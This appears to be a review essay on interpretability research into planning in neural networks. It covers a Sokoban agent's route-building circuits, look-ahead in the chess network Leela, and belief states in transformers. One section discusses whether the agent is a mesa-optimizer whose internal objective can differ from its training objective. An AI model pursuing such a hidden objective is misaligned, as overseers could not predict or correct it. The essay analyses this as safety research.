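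Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these first segments. One type carries activity straight ahead, so "box right" on one square activates "box right" on the next. Another carries it backwards, from the target towards the box. A third passes activity to a channel for a different direction, which makes the route turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

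Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a learned transition model because they encode where each move takes a box or the agent. The model is partial because the network processes each box separately and, unlike a conventional search program, has no single representation of how the whole board will look after several moves.

The encoder and the target channels add negative amounts on wall and target squares, which stops the extension kernels from continuing a route through walls or past targets. After each move, the encoder also detects the new positions of the agent and the boxes and cancels the marks for the move just made.

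When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes strongly negative, and the extension kernels carry the negative value back along the route, just as they carried the positive value forward. This weakens the route and lets an alternative grow, which Taufeeque and colleagues call backtracking. In a 20-by-20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction, and the route took the other branch and connected with the one growing from the box.

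Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, while each channel reinforces itself. The strongest direction therefore tends to grow stronger and switch the others off. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so a route for later can survive alongside the one the agent is about to carry out.

### A worked example in one row

The following example is a simplification, not a simulation of the network. A box on square 3 can move only left or right. There is a target on square 8 and a wall to the left of square 1. To reach the target, the box has to move right from squares 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The channels follow these rules:

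- In each channel, a signal of 1 starts at the box and travels one square per tick in that channel's direction.
- In the "right" channel, another signal of 1 starts on square 7, next to the target, and travels back to the box.
- One tick after a path reaches a square where a wall blocks the next push, that square receives −2. The −2 then travels back to the box.
- Signals leave their value on every square they reach, and the values add up.

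| Tick | Left, square 1 | Left, square 2 | Left, square 3 (box) | Right, square 3 (box) | Right, square 4 | Right, square 5 | Right, square 6 | Right, square 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

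On tick 2, the two halves of the right-hand path meet on square 5. The box's square doesn't yet favour either direction, because both channels have a value of 1 there. On tick 4, the signal from the target reaches the box, and "right" leads by 2 to 1. If each direction subtracts the other's value from its own, "right" has 1 and "left" has −1, so the box will move right. One tick later, the negative signal from the wall also reaches the box and removes the rest of the other path.

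In the real network, activations are fractions that decrease with distance, and kernels in different layers can extend a route by several squares in one tick.

### Evidence for the account

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the network keeps its long-term memory in the path channels. At every step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have produced from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels kept anything the network could compute in a single step but lost all older information. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent. The drop was 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels and 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path channels, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

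Without the older contents of its path channels, the network still solved over 40 per cent as many levels as before, presumably because it can rebuild a useful part of a plan in one step. The 10.5 per cent drop shows that the other channels retain useful information.

The layers' outputs, rather than their cell states, seem to carry most of the memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell states with their average values at the first tick of each step, the solve rate fell by 21.3 per cent. When they did the same to the outputs, the network solved no levels.

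The direct channel edits mentioned earlier produced at least one of the intended alternative moves in 86.3 per cent of cases for box channels and 53.2 per cent for agent channels. Edits to the local and pooled next-action channels worked in 98.9 and 99.7 per cent of cases, respectively. This is strong evidence for the last part of the account, which describes how the stored route leads to the move.

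Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence for backtracking by intervening to prevent it. In the 20-by-20 level, they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, and the decoded route then went through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when the activation on a planned square had more than halved in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activity in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions and rules that keep boxes from getting trapped. The test covers only cases that already looked like backtracking, so it doesn't measure how often the network backtracks or how many failed routes it abandons this way.

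The main causal evidence for competition comes from a single handmade level where a box can go right then down, or down then right. Both routes appeared at first, but "down" soon won. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The account also led to a fix for a failure on large boards. The researchers found that activations faded as a route grew, so the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. This rarely matters on 10-by-10 boards, the only size used in training, but the network could solve the backtracking level at 20 by 20 and not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. The account predicted that strengthening the kernels that update the hidden state would make routes reach further, which the researchers confirmed. The paper's main text says that multiplying these kernels by 1.4 solved the 40-by-40 version. However, its appendix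 says that a factor of 1.2 was enough, and shows the plan at 1.4 stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. A factor of 1.2 also let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15.

This is good evidence, because the researchers correctly predicted how a change to the weights would affect levels much larger than those in training. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the hidden state. If the path channels did nearly all the planning, the narrower change should have worked about as well.

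The extension pattern is clear when the researchers average the kernels over many channels, but most individual "box down" kernels don't show it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method that labelled channels by how well they predicted future moves found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. All the networks had short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most had the pattern of competition. This makes it unlikely that the procedure is an accident of one training run. However, the automatic labels match the manual ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7. The comparison between networks also relies on what channels predict and what their kernels look like, which is weaker evidence than the edits to the original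 network.

In the original network, the weights between directions reached their final competition pattern, with each direction reinforcing itself and inhibiting the others, after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. This fits the finding that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps.

Several behaviours remain unexplained. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. This saves steps, but nobody has found what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, where planning should matter most.

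### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC doesn't search, partly because they had found no sign of several plans existing at once. Bush and colleagues had described the process in their own DRC as an evaluative search.

The analysis of the weights shows that the network generates alternatives and chooses between them, at least for parts of a plan. In the level with two equally good routes, both are visible in the channels from the first tick, and the network keeps one and drops the other. Whether it also evaluates outcomes depends on what the strength of a path measures.

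Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path strength works like a value function, an estimate of how good a plan is. Positive and negative evidence travels along each route and adds up, and the total determines which route survives. In the worked example, "right" wins because the strength on the box's square now reflects what lies at the far end of each path.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that path strength doesn't represent a route's length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. If the example also had a target on square 1, the box would need only two pushes to the left. The signal from that target would reach the box on tick 1, so "left" would win before the right-hand path was complete, without the network comparing the two lengths.

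The researchers separated the effect of route length from that of arrival time by starting the network with two partly built routes in its hidden state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each had two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. An artificial starting state could push the network outside its normal range, but adding one square to the longer route's remaining distance reversed the choice, as the account predicts.

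A procedure that chooses whichever route connects first can still be search. Breadth-first search explores all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on. Because it reaches nearer positions first, it finds a shortest route and can stop as soon as it reaches the goal, without comparing complete routes. If checking whether a route reaches the goal counts as evaluating its outcome, the DRC does something similar. It also responds to bad outcomes, since the negative values that remove a failed route start where that route would hit a wall.

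The network doesn't seem to compare complete solutions to a level. Its channels contain strengths for separate pieces of a route, and nobody has found a quantity that ranks one overall plan above another. So the evidence for evaluation, the second condition for planning, is good for whether a single box can reach a target but much weaker for the order of pushes, the source of many of the game's difficulties.

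This may also explain why the 2024 value probes failed. They targeted the network's estimate of future reward, and path strength is a different quantity.

The researchers describe the result with varying degrees of confidence. The subtitle of *Interpreting learned search* names a transition model and a value function. The abstract of the conference version refers to part of a transition model and a "planning-like algorithm", and doesn't mention a value function. The talk slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function", which is a fair description.

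### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

The same slides describe the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as a training process. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

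We can't tell from behaviour whether a system fits this definition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designers did the searching. *Pacing outside the box*, a post by the research organisation FAR AI, had already called the DRC a mesa-optimizer because it played better with more time to think. A reader asked whether the extra ticks might just work like additional layers that extract more complex features from the board. The objection was reasonable at the time, but the analysis of the weights largely answers it.

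Two parts of the definition fit reasonably well. The agent is model-free, so the procedure came from training. The network also searches, in the limited sense that it grows alternative routes and keeps those that connect.

The explicit objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues point to path strength, which they say differs harmlessly from the training reward by ignoring the number of steps. But an objective function should give a plan the same score however the network arrived at it, and path strength depends on how the route grew. In the experiment with two partly built routes, which route won depended on how many squares each had left to complete.

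One could reply that practical search programs also use rough scores that change as the search proceeds. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, revises its estimate of a move as it tries more continuations. But these programs usually base their scores on a fixed standard, such as whether a game ends in a win. The closest equivalent in the DRC is its record of where the targets are. Routes grow backwards from the target squares, so these squares set the goal, but they don't score the plan.

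Researchers could test the claim of an explicit objective by marking an empty square as a target in the eight entity channels. If the network then built a route to that square and delivered a box there, this would show that the goal is stored separately from the procedure that pursues it. Such a result would support the claim much better than path strength does.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from a system's behaviour, from the mesa-objective, which the system actually uses in its search. The DRC illustrates this distinction even without a clear internal objective. Someone watching it on ordinary levels would conclude that it prefers short routes, but internally it favours routes that connect early. These two criteria lead to different choices only in unusual conditions, such as when researchers supply half-finished routes.

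The penalty for each step still influences the network through training. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the retraining test suggested earlier, adding an action for standing still that had a smaller penalty than a step. As that penalty fell, the agents stood still more and walked in loops less, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the pacing serves to gain time, and that training can adapt behaviour to a penalty even if no channel represents it during planning.

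Another objection is that the label may apply too easily. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes earlier work at FAR AI on a recurrent network trained to mark the route through small mazes. The network's output suggested that it gives the start and goal positive values and dead ends negative values, then lets both spread until only the route is positive. The post calls this technically a learned optimizer, but says its range of goals is too narrow for it to be much use in studying more capable systems. The post infers the procedure from pictures of the network's output, without analysing the weights, so the evidence is weaker than for the DRC.

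Unlike the maze network, the DRC learned from reward instead of correct answers, picks one of several possible routes, and uses its plans to guide a long series of actions. Its range of goals is still very narrow, since it only plans how to get boxes onto targets. Calling it a mesa-optimizer doesn't imply that it could work out how to pursue a different goal in a different environment.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that mesa-optimization is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, because networks will usually combine heuristics with fragments of search, and that the dangerous part is the ability to make long-term plans. It predicts that even networks trained on mazes or chess won't solve them by repeatedly applying one procedure, as a conventional program would. The DRC does repeatedly apply the same extension rules, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the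 post says its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The DRC also fits the post's description of a mixture fairly well, since its extension rules work alongside 21 channels that nobody can yet interpret.

On the evidence so far, "learned search procedure with a built-in goal" is a more cautious description than "mesa-optimizer". Which is correct may matter less for safety than it seems. Hubinger and colleagues focused on search because they expected systems that search to have coherent objectives and keep pursuing them in unfamiliar situations, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network could meet their definition and still behave incoherently in situations unlike its training, as the DRC does when its routes fade on a large board.

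## Whether the findings hold in other agents and games

Most of the evidence for planning so far comes from one design, DRC(3,3), playing Sokoban. Researchers have also looked for plans in other recurrent networks, in networks with no memory, and in other games:

| Network | Task | Recurrent? | What researchers decoded | Did edits change behaviour as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) | Sokoban | Yes | Routes for boxes and agent | Yes |
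| DRC(1,1) | Sokoban | Yes | Box routes, mostly short-term | Not reported |
| Two ResNets | Sokoban | No | Routes for boxes, and for the agent in one | Yes, in the one tested |
| DRC(3,3) | Mini PacMan | Yes | Squares to visit in the next 16 steps | Not tested |
| Leela | Chess | No | The player's next move but one | Yes |
| Maze agent | Mazes | No | Location of the goal | Partly |
| Agent that imagines routes | Mazes | Yes | Its designers built in the imagining | Does not apply |

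### More layers or more ticks

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per move, and a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once. Like DRC(3,3), both do nine layer passes, but DRC(1,9) uses the same weights for every pass.

After 100 million training steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2 per cent of new ordinary levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9 per cent. One-square probes decoded box and agent directions from both networks, and the decoded plans improved over five thinking steps. Edits made with the probes' weights also sent both agents along the longer route more often than random vectors did. DRC(9,1) updates its memory once per move, like an ordinary recurrent network, so an agent doesn't need several ticks per move to form a plan. Its plans do take more moves to form.

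Five thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve an extra 5.3 per cent of medium levels, but DRC(1,9) gained only 0.8 per cent, which could be chance. The plan decoded from DRC(1,9) still came to predict its moves better during those steps, so an agent can apparently settle on a course of action without improving it.

In DRC(9,1), the probes reliably decoded box directions only in layers 6 to 8 and agent directions only in layers 8 and 9. Box edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network can change its box routes only in layer 6, and that later layers keep a copy while they compute how the agent should move. Agent edits worked better in the later layers, which fits this account. However, the edits in this network had to be four times the usual strength, so they are more likely to have pushed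 the activations outside their normal range.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a much smaller network, DRC(1,1), which does a single layer pass per move. Their box probe on this network scored 72.3 on medium levels. It predicted the next few pushes well but was worse at distant ones than the probe on DRC(3,3). Thinking steps improved the plan and removed more than 60 per cent of the loops the agent walked early in a level, compared with about 75 per cent for DRC(3,3). But extra thinking steps help only DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions. The smaller network seems to plan in a similar way over shorter distances. Its training was unstable, though, and it learned differently from the DRC(1,1) of Guez and colleagues, so its size may not be the only reason for its weaker planning.

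### Networks with no memory

Both groups also trained a ResNet on Sokoban. In this feedforward design, each block of layers adds its result to its input.

The ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues has nine blocks. A box probe that read all nine at once scored 84.5, close to the score for DRC(3,3), and predicted about 80 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. This probe had an advantage because it read 1,024 numbers per square, compared with 192 for the DRC. Scores for probes on single blocks rose over the first four blocks but reached only 63.9, so different blocks probably hold different parts of the plan.

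Bush and colleagues used 24 blocks and found a similar progression. Their box probes improved until about block 10 and their agent probes until about block 16, and each then declined. They suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move. They drew the decoded box routes for four levels, and in two of them the routes formed a complete solution by block 10.

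The two groups therefore agree that a network can build long routes without memory, by extending and correcting them from one layer to the next. Only Bush and colleagues report edits, so the evidence that a ResNet follows its plan comes from one network. Those edits were most successful in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues think that the network forms an initial plan there, which later blocks refine. A strong edit that early might instead change how the network represents the board. Adding "never" to a square might have much the same effect as a wall there, and the network would then plan around it as usual. Comparing the edited activations with those for a board that has a wall on that square could help distinguish these explanations.

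### What recurrence adds

Finding a route takes many computations in sequence. A network can do these with many layers or by reusing a few layers, so recurrence isn't necessary. It also isn't sufficient, since the LSTM without a grid played poorly even with three layers and three ticks.

Recurrence lets an agent keep an unfinished plan. In the DRC, the decoded plan improves from one move to the next. In the ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues, it is about as good on the first move as on later ones, because the network starts again at each move. Only an agent that keeps its partial results can benefit from thinking steps or pacing. But an old plan can persist after the board changes, as when the DRC kept to a long route even though a shortcut had opened.

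The DRC's memory seems to help, but its benefit is hard to measure. After 2 billion training steps, the ResNet solved 59.4 per cent of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6 per cent with fewer than half as many weights. The DRC also differs in other ways, such as its gates and whole-board summary, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared networks from different points in training and found that a ResNet and a DRC with similar scores on easy levels had similar scores on hard ones. If memory were especially important for hard levels, the DRC should have done better on them.

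Removing the older contents of the DRC's path channels cut its solve rate by more than half, as described in the previous section. This measures how much a trained DRC depends on its memory, but a network trained without memory learns to solve levels without it. The ResNet's results show that many of the levels the DRC fails after this removal don't require memory.

### Longer routes

Reusing the same weights might also help a network solve longer levels. If the network extends a route by repeatedly applying the same rule, it should be able to extend the route further by running for longer.

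Taufeeque and colleagues tested the DRC on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. Its recurrent layers work on a board of any size, but its output network doesn't, so they replaced the output network with probes that read the next move from each square and a formula that combines the readings. On medium levels, this replacement chose the move with 77.9 per cent accuracy.

The modified agent solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than the training boards. Some of the larger levels had three to four times the area of a training level. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the collections also vary in difficulty.

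Zig-zag levels are a cleaner test. The agent has to push boxes along a winding corridor from one side of the board to the other, which requires a long route but few decisions. It solved these levels on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole path.

More time is not enough, because the activations fade, as described in the previous section. The network had learned a rule it could apply repeatedly, but the signal's strength suited the distances in its training levels.

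### A game with moving opponents

In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a plan made at the start can remain valid to the end. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. If the agent eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for the next 20 turns.

The agent label used in Sokoban, which covers the rest of the episode, worked poorly. With other labels, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would step off in the next 16 steps. It is less clear whether the network stores the directions of those moves. Probes for direction did much better when they could read the surrounding squares, so the network may spread that information over several squares, or the probe may be inferring directions from the squares the agent will visit.

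The decoded paths often ended at a pill or an edible ghost. The agent also changed large parts of its plan more readily than in Sokoban and seemed to consider several plans at once, which makes sense because a ghost can block a route at any moment. Bush and colleagues suspect that a fixed 16-step label only approximates what the agent represents, which would explain the fairly low scores. A label such as "the path to the next pill or ghost" might work better.

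They call these results very preliminary. They tried several labels before one worked, and they didn't edit the plan, so the decoded paths could be forecasts that the agent doesn't use. The results do show that a label from one game may fail in another, even with the same network design. A researcher who had tried only the Sokoban label would have concluded that this agent had no plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

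Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a handwritten search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a non-recurrent transformer with 15 layers. It processes each of the 64 squares separately and exchanges information between them through components called attention heads.

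"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on puzzles that require looking ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, it keeps about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then has a winning reply. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent this third move before choosing the first.

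The researchers tested this in three ways:

- **Patching.** They changed one detail of the position, such as the location of a piece, and copied the resulting activations into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For each puzzle they also found the most influential of the ordinary squares, and its average effect was only 0.55.
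- **Cutting a connection.** One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles.
- **Probing.** A simple probe could name the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

The first two results are strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move to choose its next one. Because the researchers selected positions where they expected look-ahead, the results don't show how often Leela relies on it. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent doesn't capture on the square the player has just moved to, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

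In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

The DRC and the ResNets learned Sokoban from reward alone, whereas Leela was trained on the moves that the handwritten search favoured, so it learned to imitate a planner that knows the rules. Leela is therefore weaker evidence that reward can produce planning, but it shows that look-ahead can develop in a large network that people built to win games rather than to study.

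### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to each layer's activations to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" positions, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

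The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and cutting the connection had similar but somewhat smaller effects, and probes decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead until the last part of the final layer.

Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that its late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they edited layer 13 to give the opponent's threats less weight, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit must do more than protect a solution that Leela has already found. Since the puzzles tend to reward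 aggressive moves, making Leela play more aggressively would raise its score on both sets. The layer-by-layer results are better evidence than this edit that the network overrides its own answer.

This makes it harder to predict behaviour from decoded plans, because even an accurate account of how a network plans may not predict what it does if another part of the network can overrule the plan. Edits to the DRC's plan show that the plan influences the agent's moves, but they don't rule out cases where another part of the network overrules it.

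### Goals and imagined routes in mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network without memory that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location. Changing the activations in these channels could partly redirect the agent to other squares without moving the cheese.

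This experiment resembles the test suggested earlier for the DRC, which would mark an empty square as a target in its entity channels. The result indicates that the maze agent represents where to go separately from how to get there. Control was only partial because the network stores the goal in several places and the agent also pursues other goals, depending on the maze. The experiment doesn't show that the agent represents a route to the goal.

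*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a recurrent agent that can, at each step, either move or imagine a route by sampling a sequence of actions from its own policy. The imagined route then becomes an input to the network. Imagining takes time that the agent could have spent moving, and the agent learned to imagine routes when the benefit was worth the delay.

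The designers built in the ability to imagine routes, so this agent isn't evidence that training alone produces planning. The agent did learn when to plan, which makes it a useful comparison for the DRC's pacing. Researchers had to infer from the DRC's loops and plan scores that it was gaining time to think, whereas this agent chooses to think through an explicit action that they can count.

### What AI agents could rediscover

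The study by Du and Chung, in which AI agents received the trained Sokoban network but not the paper by Bush and colleagues, gives some indication of how hard each kind of evidence is to obtain. Each team had six agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no internet access. The agents worked in an environment called Station, where they ran experiments, published papers for one another and built on earlier results. The teams recovered 75.8 per cent of the paper's 11 findings on average over three runs:

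| Kind of finding | Number | Recovered after a third of the run (%) | Recovered by the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| How plans form | 4 | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| Interventions | 3 | 63.0 | 60.5 |

Decoding was the easiest part for these teams, but other AI research systems with at least as much experiment time recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of the findings and none of the interventions. Du and Chung attribute this partly to poor early choices of what to probe for. Choosing the variable to probe was therefore a large part of the difficulty, as it was in Mini PacMan.

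The Station teams did not discover that the network extends routes both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If they missed this every time, they must have recovered about 85 per cent of the other three findings about how plans form. A probe's score can show that a plan improves, but someone has to look at the routes tick by tick and recognise the pattern to see where it grows from.

Interventions scored lower partly because of the marking scheme. One of the three findings counts only if the team tested its edits on levels designed to have a short route and a long one. The edits that Taufeeque and colleagues made in hard levels would have failed this criterion, although they are at least as informative. No run averaged more than two of the three intervention findings, as we would expect if the teams made successful edits but rarely designed such levels.

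A second experiment provides better evidence of real difficulty. Du and Chung removed two features of Station that encourage agents to persist with a line of research. The overall score fell to 57.9 per cent, with a pronounced drop in interventions. The agents kept probing for new variables instead of using the ones they had found to change the player's behaviour. An intervention depends on first decoding a variable successfully, and it can still fail for many reasons that a probe's score doesn't measure.

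Some of the models may have seen the original paper in training, since it came out in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. The other systems used the same models and did poorly, which suggests that this didn't help much. Chung co-wrote both papers, though the researchers settled on the 11 findings before the runs began. None of the 11 involves tracing the procedure through the weights, so the study doesn't show whether AI agents could have produced that kind of evidence.

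## Beliefs, plans and goals in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all language models are transformers, as is the chess network Leela. Every token has its own list of activations, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to this list, and attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

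A transformer can access its activations for any earlier token in its input, so it has less need than a recurrent agent for a single up-to-date summary. Theory therefore gives weaker reasons to expect a belief state at each token, and researchers have had to look for one.

### Beliefs in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. The true state changes at random, and the network receives only the tokens the process emits.

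One of their examples repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which step comes next, and has to work it out from the tokens:

| Tokens seen | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
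| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A network that stored only its next-token prediction could not distinguish the three beliefs, so it would predict the following token less accurately.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one step. The belief geometry is the pattern of all the beliefs a reader can reach. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process whose beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from 64 activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal, even on held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre.

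In this process, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that represented only its next prediction would give the same result. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But the regression worked only when it read all the layers together, so a probe on any single layer would have missed the belief.

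*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention could build up such beliefs by moving information within the triangle.

### An accurate probe that points the wrong way

Shai and colleagues decoded the network's beliefs but did not edit them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited beliefs in the same fractal-trained network. Edits based on an ordinary regression probe had almost no effect, although the probe decoded the belief nearly perfectly.

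The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. If one describes the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the target and the activity along that direction, v is the variance of that activity, n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so λ is 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that hardly varies and that the network may ignore. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

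In the real network, the ordinary probe put 91.5 per cent of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance. A probe with a suitable penalty decoded the belief less accurately, with a squared error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001. But edits made with the penalised probe changed the network's predictions nearly as Bayes' rule requires, with an error of 0.002 after an edit, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by how well the edits worked, though they tried only about a dozen candidates. The edits show that the network uses its belief, which someone who tried only the more accurate probe would have wrongly ruled out.

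### Several beliefs at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that when the variables are independent, transformers represent the belief about each one along its own set of directions, perpendicular to those for the others. This saves space, since separate beliefs about ten yes-or-no facts take 10 numbers, while a joint belief takes 1,023.

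*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. A transformer trained on the agents' joint behaviour kept a separate belief about each. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, its predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those the new belief implied. Some other processes were harder to steer. If large models also keep their beliefs separate, researchers could study one hidden variable without first listing all the others.

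### Beliefs in full-sized models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. They gave each model 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, with no further training. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the variance in the belief. Editing the belief in the last third of the layers shifted the predictions towards those the new belief implied, but injecting a random belief did not.

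Some of that accuracy may come from simpler information. For three of the four families of process, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with little or no dependence between tokens. The results of the edits are also ambiguous, because a belief includes a next-token prediction, and changing that prediction alone might produce the effect. Balcells and colleagues could edit the rest of the belief and detect the change in later layers, but they leave open whether that change affects predictions for later tokens.

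The evidence gets weaker as the text becomes more natural. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5 per cent chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear probe on this transformer explained 49 per cent of the variance in the correct belief about which direction was active. On the same text, a probe on a network trained on prose with random switches instead of the ring reached 41 per cent. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only a little from having learned which one tends to follow.

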